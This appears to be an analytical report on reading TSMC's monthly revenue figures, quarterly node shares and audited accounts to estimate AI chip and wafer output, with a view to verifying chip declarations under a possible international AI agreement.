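# What TSMC's quarterly and monthly disclosures reveal about AI chip output

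## What TSMC makes for AI and what it publishes

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), based in Hsinchu, Taiwan, is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It sells no chips under its own name. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC counted 534 customers and 12,682 products, including chips for phones, cars and game consoles. It also makes the logic chips inside most AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models in data centers. Nvidia, which designs accelerators, reportedly overtook Apple as TSMC's largest customer in 2025, with 19% of revenue, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2025 Overseas Split* (2026).

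TSMC's position is strongest at the newest process nodes, or generations of manufacturing technology. Node names (5 nm, 3 nm, 2 nm) no longer correspond to the size of any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number means a newer process that usually fits more transistors into the same area. TSMC holds the vast majority of the world's capacity at 3 nm and 5 nm, according to *AI Chip Components*, a set of estimates by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. TSMC also has almost all of the global capacity for CoWoS, the packaging method that most high-end accelerators need.

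This concentration is why one company's accounts might matter to an international agreement on AI. If governments agreed to limit or register AI chips, chipmakers or states would declare how many had been produced, and a verifier would want other evidence to check those declarations against. TSMC already publishes financial figures on a fixed timetable for investors and securities regulators, who have their own reasons to want them to be accurate. A chipmaker that understated its output would have to make the false number fit those figures or falsify the accounts as well. However, the accounts are in money and cover every kind of chip TSMC makes, while a declaration would be in wafers or accelerators. The accounts also exclude the chips that Chinese foundries make for designers such as Huawei.

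### From order to finished accelerator

Nvidia, AMD, Google (TPUs) and Amazon (Trainium) design most AI accelerators. Epoch AI tracks these four companies, which together use the large majority of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and several smaller firms also design accelerators.

After the designer finishes a design and places an order, TSMC prepares a set of masks, the patterned plates through which light prints the circuit onto silicon. TSMC then builds up the circuit layer by layer on a wafer, a silicon disc 12 inches across. This takes weeks and leaves dozens of copies of the same large chip on the wafer, each called a die. Accelerator dies mostly come from the 5 nm and 3 nm families. *Chip manufacturing*, from heise online, reports that Nvidia was still using N4, an improved version in the 5 nm family, for its accelerators at the start of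 2026.

TSMC then tests the dies and saws the wafer apart, a step called dicing. To work as an accelerator, a die also needs very fast access to memory, which comes from stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In its annual report, TSMC describes CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) as a service that integrates several logic chips with HBM stacks. The chips and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring that carries data between them. TSMC processes many interposers together as a wafer, cuts them apart and mounts each finished module on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board.

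The trade therefore uses "wafer" for both logic wafers, which yield dies, and CoWoS wafers, which yield packages. A company can run short of capacity for either one. Packages have been growing, and larger ones hold more silicon and memory, but fewer fit on a CoWoS wafer. TSMC measures package size in reticles, a reticle being the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. It has produced 3.5-reticle packages since 2024, expects to finish qualifying a 5.5-reticle version in 2026 and has a 9.5-reticle version in development.

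After packaging, TSMC or a specialist firm runs a final test, and the chips are delivered. Nvidia and AMD hold their own stocks of finished chips, while manufacturing partners hold them for Google and Amazon. Other companies mount the accelerators on boards and build the boards into servers.

To match chip sales with their components, Epoch AI assumes that the logic wafer came 12 weeks before the sale, and the packaging and memory 8 weeks before it. On that basis, an accelerator sold at the end of December used its logic wafer in early October and its CoWoS packaging in early November. TSMC may therefore record the wafer and the packaging in different months, and the chip's designer may record the sale in a different quarter from both.

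TSMC earns revenue from masks, processed wafers, packaging and any testing it does. heise online calculated from TSMC's fourth-quarter 2025 results that about 85% of revenue came from making chips and most of the rest from advanced packaging. Memory makers earn the revenue from HBM, and the designer receives the difference between an accelerator's cost and its selling price. Nvidia's sales can therefore rise through higher prices or a change in product mix, even if TSMC makes no more wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' accelerators used roughly $53 billion of components in 2025, including memory, substrates, boards and assembly as well as TSMC's part.

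### Wafers, dies, accelerators and computing power

"AI chip output" can refer to several quantities that are easy to confuse, such as wafers, working dies and finished accelerators. Suppose a logic wafer has room for 60 large dies and three quarters of them work, which leaves 45. If each accelerator needs two dies, the wafer is enough for 22 accelerators, and if one package in twenty then fails, about 21 reach a customer. A designer whose accelerator needs only one die of the same size would get about 43 from an identical wafer. Converting wafers to accelerators therefore requires knowing the size of the die, the number of dies in a package and the yield, meaning the share of dies or packages that work. Designers often publish the number of dies, and outsiders can measure a die's area, but yield is much harder to find out.

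Counts also differ because production takes months. According to Epoch AI, for example, some of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators had left the wafer factory but had not yet reached packaging at the end of the third quarter of 2025. They had used logic wafers but no CoWoS capacity or HBM, so they would appear in that quarter's wafer count but not in its count of finished accelerators. Such differences matter less over a full year, which is one reason Epoch AI trusts its annual estimates more than its quarterly ones.

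Estimating computing power takes a further step, because accelerators of different models and generations differ widely in how many calculations they perform per second. A million older accelerators may do less work than half a million new ones. An agreement to limit the training of large AI models would presumably be concerned with computing power, but an inspector at a factory gate could at best count wafers or boxes. Converting those counts into computing power requires knowing which accelerator models the factory was making, and TSMC does not publish that.

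TSMC publishes some physical quantities. According to its annual report, the factories of TSMC and its subsidiaries had an annual capacity of more than 17 million "12-inch equivalent" wafers in 2025. The figure covers every process node, with the smaller wafers of older factories converted into 12-inch ones. It also measures capacity rather than actual output, which may have been lower.

### The calendar of disclosures

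TSMC's shares trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange and its depositary shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, so it must follow both Taiwanese and US securities law. Its regular disclosures are as follows.

| Disclosure | When it appears | What it contains | Does the law require it? | Do auditors check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue | By the 10th of the next month | One total for net revenue | Yes, in Taiwan | No |
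| Quarterly release | About two weeks after the quarter ends | Revenue, profit, margins, revenue shares by process node, guidance | Company practice | Not at that point |
| Management report | Same day as the release | The results in tables, with revenue by market and region, and capital spending | Company practice | Not at that point |
| Earnings call | Same day as the release | Prepared remarks and answers to analysts | Company practice | No |
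| Quarterly financial statements | Within 45 days of the end of the first three quarters | Full accounts with notes | Yes, in Taiwan | Yes, a review |
| Annual financial statements | Within three months of the year's end | Full accounts with notes | Yes, in Taiwan | Yes, a full audit |
| Annual report | Before the shareholders' meeting | Business, capacity, technology, subsidiaries | Yes, in Taiwan | Only the financial statements |
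| Form 20-F | Within four months of the year's end | Annual report for US investors | Yes, in the United States | Only the financial statements |

TSMC's monthly revenue report is unusual. Article 36 of Taiwan's Securities and Exchange Act requires it, while American securities law has no equivalent rule, so Nvidia's investors have to wait for quarterly results. According to Taipei City Government's *List concerning what information Publicly-held companies should announce to the public* (2013), listed companies outside the financial sector must enter each month's consolidated operating revenue, which includes revenue from subsidiaries, in the Market Observation Post System, a public filing website, by the 10th of the following month. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026), a report for the Korean outlet iNews24, noted in October 2026 that the practice continues.

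The rule produces very little text. On 10 September 2026, TSMC (2026) announced net revenue of NT$514.81 billion for August, with the percentage changes from July and from August 2025 and a running total for the year. It gave no breakdown by process node, market or customer. The company's running table, *2026 Monthly Revenue* (TSMC, 2026), notes that the year's figures are unaudited, but they match the quarterly total. The table lists revenue of NT$410,726 million for April, NT$416,975 million for May and NT$442,680 million for June, which add up to NT$1,270,381 million. In its quarterly release, TSMC (2026) reported NT$1,270.38 billion for the same three months. The monthly numbers seem to come from the same books as the quarterly ones and are available earlier.

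The quarterly release adds the first detail about what kind of silicon the company sold. The release for the quarter that ended on 30 June 2026 came out on 16 July. It gives revenue, profit, each advanced node's share of wafer revenue (30% for 3 nm, for example), and a range for the next quarter's revenue and margins. It doesn't split revenue by market, but the management report and the earnings call do. The call began at 2 p.m. Taiwan time on the same day. On it, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said that high-performance computing, a category that includes accelerators along with many other chips, made up 66% of revenue, and that capital spending for the quarter was US$15.7 billion (LSEG, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

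The full quarterly accounts follow some weeks later and attract far less attention. They are still more useful than the release for many purposes, because their notes break revenue down in NT dollars, between wafers and other services and by region, market and process node. The release gives the node shares only as whole percentages. Taiwanese law also requires the chairperson, the managers and the principal accounting officer to declare that the accounts contain no misrepresentations or omissions.

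These disclosures overlap in time. TSMC released its results for the third quarter of 2026 on 15 October. It published its October revenue, NT$586.89 billion, on 10 November (黃, 2026, *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*, in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk). The reviewed third-quarter accounts were due by 14 November, 45 days after the quarter ended. An observer in mid-November thus had reviewed accounts up to September and a single unaudited revenue figure for October. October's revenue will be part of an audited total only in the annual accounts, which are due at the end of March 2027.

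TSMC's annual figures also come out in stages. On 9 January 2026, TSMC (2026) announced its December revenue and its total for 2025, NT$3,809.05 billion. *The Taiwan Monthly* (2024), a newsletter of the Taiwan Stock Exchange (TWSE), describes a rule requiring listed companies to publish unaudited full-year financial information within 75 days of the year's end. The exchange is phasing in the rule by size of company capital. Audited statements are due within three months of the year's end, and TSMC (2026) filed its Form 20-F with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 16 April.

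TSMC's annual report includes information that its monthly and quarterly disclosures don't. For example, it lists revenue by subsidiary, including NT$66.8 billion for the Arizona subsidiary in 2025. This would be useful to a verifier who wanted to know which country the chips were made in, but the report is published months after the chips have shipped.

### Audited figures, unaudited figures and spoken remarks

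The disclosures differ in how much weight they can bear, and for an estimate of chip output the difference is worth keeping in view.

The strongest evidence is in the figures that outside accountants have examined. They audit the annual statements, which involves testing records, confirming balances with third parties and attending stock counts. They review the quarterly statements by questioning management and looking for implausible movements in the numbers, but they test much less and so give weaker assurance. In both cases they assess whether sales took place and are recorded in the right period. Their conclusion does not depend on whether a particular 3 nm wafer ended up in an AI accelerator or a laptop, provided that the customer paid for it and the company put the sale in the right category.

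TSMC's monthly revenue figures are unaudited, as are the percentages in its quarterly release and management report when they first appear. There is no particular reason to distrust them, because TSMC would have to correct a false monthly total within weeks or carry it into accounts that its officers must vouch for and accountants will examine. Rounding does make the percentages less precise. A reported share of 3% could be anything from 2.5% to just under 3.5%, a range equal to a third of the revenue that 3% implies.

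Remarks on the earnings call are less exact evidence. They include much that is available nowhere else, particularly on packaging, for which TSMC publishes no capacity figure, but executives choose what to answer and how precisely. In July 2026 Sunny Lin, an analyst at the bank UBS, asked for a three-year forecast of capital spending. Huang declined to give a number but said the next three years would be "even more significantly higher" than the past three. When asked about the company's new investment in Arizona, chief executive C.C. Wei first put the number of additional factories at "Many", and then at probably four or more. The wording also needs some care because the transcript is edited. Part of Huang's opening summary is in brackets, with a note that the company added it after the call.

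Guidance belongs with the remarks, even when TSMC puts it in writing, because it is a forecast. The company opens its calls by warning that such statements carry significant risks and uncertainties. In July, TSMC expected third-quarter revenue of between US$44.6 billion and US$45.8 billion. 박 reported that actual revenue was US$46.72 billion, 2% above the top of the range.

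## Reading the monthly revenue report

The monthly report's single unaudited total, in New Taiwan dollars (NT$), comes without wafer counts or prices as well as without any breakdown of sales. In simplified form, the total is:

Net revenue in NT$ = exchange rate × (quantity × US dollar price, added up over every product and service)

TSMC's monthly revenue total includes AI accelerators, so making more of them raises it. A weaker Taiwan dollar, a price rise or a new iPhone also raises it. An analyst therefore has to correct for these other causes as far as possible before looking for the effect of AI in what remains.

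The table gives the 2026 figures up to October. The figures up to August come from TSMC's own list. *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026) gives September's figure, and 黃 reported October's in November. The last column divides each total by the number of days in the month.

| Month (2026) | Net revenue (NT$ billion) | Change from previous month | Change from a year earlier | Revenue per day (NT$ billion) |
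|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 401.3 | +19.8% | +36.8% | 12.9 |
| February | 317.7 | −20.8% | +22.2% | 11.3 |
| March | 415.2 | +30.7% | +45.2% | 13.4 |
| April | 410.7 | −1.1% | +17.5% | 13.7 |
| May | 417.0 | +1.5% | +30.1% | 13.5 |
| June | 442.7 | +6.2% | +67.9% | 14.8 |
| July | 467.6 | +5.6% | +44.7% | 15.1 |
| August | 514.8 | +10.1% | +53.3% | 16.6 |
| September | 511.9 | −0.6% | +54.6% | 17.1 |
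| October | 586.9 | +14.7% | +59.7% | 18.9 |

### Converting to US dollars

TSMC sets most of its prices in US dollars, so the same chips bring in more Taiwan dollars when the Taiwan dollar is weak. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was NT$1,494.24 billion, up 50.9% from NT$989.92 billion a year earlier (TSMC, 2025). In US dollars, revenue rose 41.2%, from $33.10 billion to $46.72 billion. Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, attributes the difference between the two growth rates to currency movements. Dividing each quarter's Taiwan dollar revenue by its US dollar revenue gives average exchange rates of NT$29.91 per US dollar in 2025 and NT$31.98 in 2026, an increase of 6.9%. Combined with the 41.2% growth in US dollars, that increase accounts for the 50.9% growth in Taiwan dollars (1.412 × 1.069 ≈ 1.509).

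Growth can also be lower in Taiwan dollars than in US dollars. TSMC's first-quarter release, as republished by SemiWiki (2026), shows revenue up 35.1% in Taiwan dollars. In its presentation for that quarter, TSMC (2026) gave an average rate of NT$31.59 per US dollar, against NT$32.88 a year earlier, which makes growth in US dollars 40.6%. Over the first three quarters of 2026, growth was 35%, 36% and 51% in Taiwan dollars, but 41%, 34% and 41% in US dollars. An observer who looked only at the Taiwan dollar figures would have concluded that TSMC's business had suddenly sped up in the third quarter.

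Converting a single month is less exact, because TSMC publishes no monthly figure in US dollars. The right rate would be the month's average, but news outlets often use the rate on the day they publish. The result is sometimes close. KSL's *TSMC's third-quarter revenue surges to record, beating market forecast* (2026), a Reuters story, added up three monthly totals to get $46.71 billion, a week before TSMC reported $46.72 billion. October's total was harder to convert. EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026) gives $17.81 billion, while EconoTimes' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. Reports 59.7% October Revenue Gain* (2026) repeats CNBC's conversion of $17.88 billion. At the rate TSMC assumed for its fourth-quarter guidance, NT$31.8 to the dollar, the total would be $18.46 billion, almost 4% more than the lower figure.

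### Uneven months and uneven bases

TSMC's revenue was a fifth lower in February 2026 than in January. February has three fewer days, which explains about half of the drop. The Lunar New Year may explain some of the rest, since it came in mid-February. In 2025 it came in late January, which also distorts the comparison with a year earlier. Revenue fell slightly from August to September 2026 too, but September is a day shorter, and revenue per day rose by almost 3%.

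Year-on-year growth depends as much on the earlier month as on the later one. TSMC (2026) reported growth of 17.5% for April and 67.9% for June. The reported growth rates imply revenue of about NT$350 billion in April 2025, NT$321 billion in May 2025 and NT$264 billion in June 2025. These add up to within NT$0.1 billion of the quarterly total of NT$933.79 billion in RTTNews' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. Ltd. Q2 Profit Advances* (2025), so the estimates are sound. Revenue fell by a quarter between April and June 2025 and rose by 8% between April and June 2026, so most of the apparent acceleration came from the weak June in 2025. Three-month totals are generally a better guide than single months, and growth over the whole quarter was 36.0%.

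### Phone launches, prices and unsold wafers

Apple releases new iPhones each autumn, and TSMC makes their processors. These launches can change TSMC's revenue more than AI does. According to BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*, smartphone revenue rose 11% in the fourth quarter of 2025, to 32% of the total, while high-performance computing revenue rose 4%, to 55%. Smartphones added about NT$33 billion and high-performance computing about NT$22 billion, but the monthly totals would have shown only the combined revenue. In the next quarter, smartphone revenue fell 11%, according to DIGITIMES (2026), although total revenue grew.

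The monthly report also doesn't separate price from quantity. TSMC's first-quarter presentation gives some idea of the difference, because it includes wafer shipments. TSMC shipped 4.17 million 12-inch equivalent wafers, 28.1% more than a year earlier, while revenue in US dollars rose 40.6%. Revenue per wafer therefore rose about 10%. Some of that may be higher prices for the same product. Newer process nodes, whose wafers cost more, would also raise it, as would packaging, which brings in revenue without adding wafers. An analyst who assumed that wafer shipments grew as fast as revenue would have overstated their growth by almost half.

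Monthly revenue can also lag production, because TSMC records revenue when it sells a wafer, which may be some time after finishing it. DIGITIMES reported that TSMC's inventory reached 80 days in the first quarter of 2026, meaning the stock would last 80 days at the current rate of sales. It linked this level to stockpiling for the expansion of 2 nm production and to strong demand for 3 nm. BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025) gave a figure of 74 days for the third quarter of 2025. The silicon in inventory, finished or half-finished, had not yet appeared in any month's revenue.

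### The October 2026 report

October's revenue of NT$586.89 billion was TSMC's highest for any month so far, and 59.7% above the NT$367.47 billion that TSMC (2025) reported for October 2025. The October 2025 figure equals $11.85 billion at the average exchange rate for the fourth quarter of 2025, NT$31.01 to the US dollar. Growth in US dollars was therefore between 50% and 56%, depending on which conversion of the new figure is right.

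Revenue rose 14.7% from September to October, but it also rose 11.0% between the same months in 2025. This October's revenue was therefore only about 3% higher than it would have been with a rise like last year's. A weaker Taiwan dollar could account for that difference, since the exchange rate used in news reports went from about NT$32.0 per US dollar in early October to about NT$32.9 on 10 November. One earlier year is weak evidence of a seasonal pattern, and October's average exchange rate was probably somewhere between those two. Still, after these corrections, little of the rise is left for a surge in AI chips to explain.

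TSMC expects fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion. The midpoint is 14% above the third quarter and 58% above the fourth quarter of 2025, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026). At NT$31.8 per dollar, the range is NT$1,663 billion to NT$1,727 billion, and 黃 calculated that October supplied about 34% of the midpoint. At the early November exchange rate, October supplied almost exactly a third, which would put revenue on schedule rather than slightly ahead.

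TSMC is due to publish November's revenue by 10 December 2026, and an observer can calculate beforehand what figure would be unremarkable. At NT$31.8 to the US dollar, November and December must average between NT$538 billion and NT$570 billion, less than October, for the quarter to finish within guidance. Revenue in November 2025 was NT$343.61 billion, according to insideHPC's *TSMC November Revenue up 25% YoY* (2025), so a November figure in that range would be 57% to 66% higher than a year earlier but no more than TSMC had already forecast. If the exchange rate stayed at NT$32.9, even NT$583 billion, a 70% increase, would only put the quarter on course for the midpoint of the guidance.

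### Checking the totals

A quarter's three monthly revenue totals should add up to its quarterly revenue, as they did for April to June. The totals for July, August and September 2026 add up to NT$1,494,243 million, which also matches the quarterly revenue. This check would not catch a sale moved from one month to another within the same quarter, because the sum would stay the same.

Results can also be compared with TSMC's guidance. TSMC (2024) forecast revenue for the fourth quarter of 2024, and TSMC (2025) for the fourth quarter of 2025. The January release (TSMC, 2026) and the April release (TSMC, 2026) give the forecasts for the first and second quarters of 2026. In the table, the results for the fourth quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026 are calculated from later growth rates and the average exchange rate.

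| Quarter | Guidance (US$ billion) | Result (US$ billion) | Result compared with midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 26.1–26.9 | 26.9 | +1.4% |
| Q4 2025 | 32.2–33.4 | 33.7 | +2.8% |
| Q1 2026 | 34.6–35.8 | 35.9 | +2.0% |
| Q2 2026 | 39.0–40.2 | 40.2 | +1.5% |
| Q3 2026 | 44.6–45.8 | 46.7 | +3.4% |

TSMC's forecasts are accurate but cautious. Every result in the table is at the top of the range or above it, so the top of the range is a better prediction than the middle. If the pattern of the last four quarters holds, revenue for the fourth quarter of 2026 will be about $54.1 billion to $55.1 billion. The errors look larger when expressed as growth. On the July call, TSMC (2026) put the midpoint of its third-quarter forecast at 12% above second-quarter revenue, and the result was 16% above.

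TSMC gives guidance two weeks into the quarter, when many of the wafers it will sell are already in its factories, which helps it forecast so well. This limits how much a verifier can learn from comparing revenue with guidance. A result far from the guidance would point to something TSMC had not planned, such as an earthquake or a cancelled order. If TSMC had planned to make more accelerators than it declared, it would presumably have included the revenue in the forecast, and the result would match.

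### How large a change in AI output would show

Given this record, quarterly revenue 5% above or below the expected figure would stand out. Monthly revenue is noisier and TSMC gives no guidance for it, so a monthly gap would probably have to be at least 5% to look unusual. For October, 5% is NT$29 billion, or about $0.9 billion.

How much AI output this represents depends on accelerators' share of TSMC's revenue. Accelerator output has to change by 20% to move total revenue by 5% if that share is a quarter, or by 10% if it is half. The share can't be higher than that of high-performance computing as a whole, which was 68% in the third quarter, so the change would have to exceed 7% even if accelerators made up that entire category. The change would also have to be sudden, because an extra 1% or 2% a month would be indistinguishable from expected growth.

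If TSMC earns $2,000 for the silicon and packaging in each accelerator, a round figure chosen only for illustration, the $0.9 billion threshold corresponds to about 450,000 accelerators in one month. A batch of 50,000, enough for a substantial training cluster, would bring in only $100 million, or about 0.6% of October's revenue.

A visible change in monthly revenue would not be enough to identify the cause either. A change of NT$29 billion could come from a 5% fall in the Taiwan dollar, a 5% rise in average prices, or about a day and a half of shipments slipping from one month into the next. Smartphones are 21% of revenue, so an increase of about a quarter in phone chip sales could also produce it. Changes can also cancel out, so revenue could stay flat while accelerator sales rise and phone chip sales fall.

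Press coverage tends to add a cause that the monthly report omits. Reuters credited the record third quarter to demand for AI, while analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC posts record quarterly revenue, highest-ever September sales* (2026) credited AI and smartphone orders. 黃 credited both the iPhone season and AI for October's revenue. These explanations are plausible, but the monthly totals cannot confirm them. TSMC published a breakdown of third-quarter revenue a week after the September total. 金融界's *台积电三季度业绩超预期创新高，魏哲家称全年美元营收预计增长约44%* (2026) reports that revenue from high-performance computing grew by 22% from the previous quarter and revenue from smartphones by 10%. TSMC will not publish a breakdown that includes October until January 2027, and it will cover only the quarter as a whole.

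## Estimating wafer output from revenue by process node

The percentages for each process node in TSMC's quarterly release allow an estimate in wafers instead of money. An analyst works out how much revenue came from one node, then divides it by the price of a wafer at that node:

Wafers at a node = net revenue × wafer share of net revenue × node's share of wafer revenue ÷ average wafer price

Net revenue is the quarterly total, in US dollars because analysts usually estimate wafer prices in dollars. The wafer share is the part of that total TSMC earns from processed wafers rather than from packaging, testing, masks and other services. The node's share is the percentage in the release. The average wafer price is the average amount customers pay for a finished 12-inch wafer at that node, which TSMC doesn't publish.

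For 3 nm in the fourth quarter of 2025, $33.73 billion × 0.85 × 0.28 gives $8.03 billion, or about 401,000 wafers at $20,000 each.

The formula estimates how many wafers TSMC sold, which can differ from how many it finished or started. TSMC's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 list finished goods of NT$31.9 billion, about a week of sales at cost, so the numbers finished and sold are probably close. Work in process was NT$213.0 billion, up 13% in three months. So while TSMC is expanding, the formula gives a lower figure than a count of wafers started would.

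### Wafer revenue is less than net revenue

TSMC's node percentages are shares of wafer revenue, but a common mistake is to apply them to net revenue. For example, TSMC reports that 5 nm made up 33% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while TrendForce's *TSMC’s 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026) describes the same 33% as a share of TSMC's sales.

The quarterly release doesn't include wafers' share of net revenue, but that share can be calculated from Epoch AI's figures for revenue by node. For the fourth quarter of 2025, Epoch AI puts revenue at $8.01 billion for 3 nm and $10.08 billion for 5 nm. TSMC's *Operating Results Review*, the management report for that quarter, gives their shares of wafer revenue as 28% and 35%. Dividing each revenue figure by its share gives total wafer revenue of $28.6 billion or $28.8 billion, about 85% of net revenue.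 The same calculation gives 86% to 87% for the fourth quarter of 2024 and 87% to 88% for the third quarter of 2025.

Skipping this step overstates every wafer count by 14% to 18%. In the example above, the 3 nm count would be 472,000 instead of 401,000. The error will grow if packaging revenue rises faster than wafer revenue, because the wafer share will then fall.

The notes to the quarterly accounts give wafer revenue for each node, so an analyst can convert those figures at the quarter's average exchange rate without estimating the wafer share. Until the accounts appear, the analyst has to use the rounded percentages and an assumed wafer share.

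### Epoch AI's wafer counts for 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI used this method to estimate how many advanced wafers were available to chip designers. It divided TSMC's revenue from each of the 3 nm and 5 nm families by a range of possible wafer prices.

| Price per wafer | 5 nm | 4 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $16,000 | $16,000 | $17,000 |
| Median | $17,500 | $18,500 | $20,000 |
| High | $19,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 |

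The low and high prices are the 5th and 95th percentiles of Epoch AI's estimates. TSMC includes 4 nm chips in its 5 nm figure, and the 5 nm wafer counts below are based on the median 5 nm price. At the 4 nm price, the counts would be about 5% lower.

The next table shows Epoch AI's median estimates for TSMC. It also includes 3 nm estimates from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, which Epoch AI used as a cross-check. The last column divides Epoch AI's 3 nm revenue by SemiAnalysis's wafer count.

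| Quarter | 3 nm revenue (US$ billion) | 3 nm wafers, Epoch AI | 5 nm revenue (US$ billion) | 5 nm wafers, Epoch AI | 3 nm wafers, SemiAnalysis | Implied 3 nm price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 1.45 | 72,000 | 6.07 | 347,000 | – | – |
| Q2 2024 | 2.79 | 139,000 | 6.48 | 370,000 | – | – |
| Q3 2024 | 4.02 | 201,000 | 6.35 | 363,000 | – | – |
| Q4 2024 | 6.01 | 300,000 | 7.92 | 453,000 | – | – |
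| Q1 2025 | 4.87 | 244,000 | 7.74 | 442,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
| Q2 2025 | 6.03 | 302,000 | 9.33 | 533,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
| Q3 2025 | 6.64 | 332,000 | 10.81 | 617,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Q4 2025 | 8.01 | 400,000 | 10.08 | 576,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |

Epoch AI's 3 nm wafer counts are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, and about 8% higher over the whole of 2025. If SemiAnalysis's counts are right, the average 3 nm wafer cost about $21,600 that year, near the top of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI suggests its fixed price may explain the difference. The real average price changes as customers move between versions of the 3 nm process, and it depends on their contracts, the volumes they commit to and whether they buy early or mature capacity. Epoch AI uses a slightly lower 3 nm price, about $19,000, when it estimates what chips cost to make.

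Assuming a fixed price per wafer also affects the estimated trend. Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC sold 79% more 3 nm wafers and 41% more 5 nm wafers in 2025 than in 2024, but these percentages are the growth rates of revenue at each node. If TSMC raised its prices by 5% and made the same number of wafers, the estimate would still rise by 5%.

### The third quarter of 2026

The percentages for the third quarter of 2026 differ noticeably from those of a year earlier. The table's figures up to the end of 2025 come from the management report, and those for the first two quarters of 2026 come from TSMC's releases. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports the third-quarter figures.

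| Quarter | Net revenue (US$ billion) | 2 nm | 3 nm | 5 nm | 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 26.88 | – | 26% | 34% | 14% |
| Q3 2025 | 33.10 | – | 23% | 37% | 14% |
| Q4 2025 | 33.73 | – | 28% | 35% | 14% |
| Q1 2026 | 35.90 | – | 25% | 36% | 13% |
| Q2 2026 | 40.20 | 3% | 30% | 33% | 11% |
| Q3 2026 | 46.72 | 8% | 33% | 28% | 10% |

A node's share of revenue can fall without a drop in its wafer output, because TSMC's total revenue is growing. The 7 nm share fell from 14% to 10% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, but revenue from the node stayed at roughly $4 billion.

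If wafers made up 86% of net revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which is within the range for earlier quarters, wafer revenue was $46.72 billion × 0.86, or $40.18 billion. The next table divides this revenue among the nodes and converts each amount to a number of wafers. The wafer prices for 3 nm and 5 nm are Epoch AI's medians, while those for 2 nm and 7 nm are round figures chosen only for illustration.

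| Node | Share of wafer revenue | Revenue (US$ billion) | Assumed price | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 8% | 3.21 | $30,000 | 107,000 |
| 3 nm | 33% | 13.26 | $20,000 | 663,000 |
| 5 nm | 28% | 11.25 | $17,500 | 643,000 |
| 7 nm | 10% | 4.02 | $10,000 | 402,000 |

On these assumptions, TSMC sold about 1.3 million wafers from the 3 nm and 5 nm families in the quarter, or roughly 435,000 a month.

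Changing one input at a time shows where the uncertainty comes from.

| Input that varies | 3 nm wafers | 5 nm wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding of the node share | 653,000–673,000 | 631,000–654,000 |
| Wafer share of 85% to 88% | 655,000–678,000 | 635,000–658,000 |
| Epoch AI's low and high prices | 603,000–780,000 | 592,000–703,000 |
| All three at their extremes | 587,000–810,000 | 575,000–732,000 |

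For 3 nm, the price range leaves an uncertainty of 177,000 wafers, about nine times as much as rounding does. Once published, the accounts give exact revenue by node, which removes the first two sources of error but not the uncertainty about price, so the estimate improves only a little.

Rounding matters more for a node with a small share. The 2 nm share rose from 3% in the second quarter to 8% in the third, which suggests that 2 nm revenue roughly tripled. But the unrounded shares could have been 3.4% and 7.5%, or 2.5% and 8.4%, so 2 nm revenue could have grown by a factor of about 2.5 to almost 4.

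### Wafer prices in 2026

Epoch AI chose its wafer prices for 2024 and 2025, so they may be too low for 2026. In October 2025, heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* (2025) reported that the industry expected TSMC to raise prices. A year later, 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026) reported chairman C.C. Wei's statement that wafer prices would differ by manufacturing location and technology. The average wafer price at a node can therefore change when production moves to another country, even if prices for wafers made in Taiwan don't rise.

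Without a published wafer price, one alternative is to divide revenue by estimated production to get an average. TrendForce reports an estimate by the investment firm Wedbush that TSMC started 150,000 3 nm wafers a month in the first half of 2026 and would start 180,000 a month early in the fourth quarter. TSMC's 3 nm revenue in the first half was about $18.1 billion, again assuming that wafers bring in 86% of TSMC's revenue. Dividing that by the estimated 900,000 wafers started in those six months gives $20,100 per wafer, almost exactly Epoch AI's median.

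The match may be a coincidence, because a wafer takes months to make. TSMC probably sold many of the wafers it started between January and June a quarter later, between April and September. Revenue from 3 nm was higher in those months, about $23.6 billion, and dividing it by the same 900,000 wafers gives $26,300 per wafer. For the third quarter, monthly production of 150,000 to 180,000 wafers would imply a price of roughly $24,600 to $29,500, well above Epoch AI's range.

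TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, gives reason to doubt that prices rose so much. An increase from $20,000 to $26,000 per wafer would bring in about $3 billion more for the same 510,000 wafers without raising the cost of making them, which would add more than two percentage points to the margin. 黃 reports that the margin instead fell by 1.3 points from the second quarter to the third, to 66.4%. This is not conclusive, because early 2 nm production was pulling the margin down.

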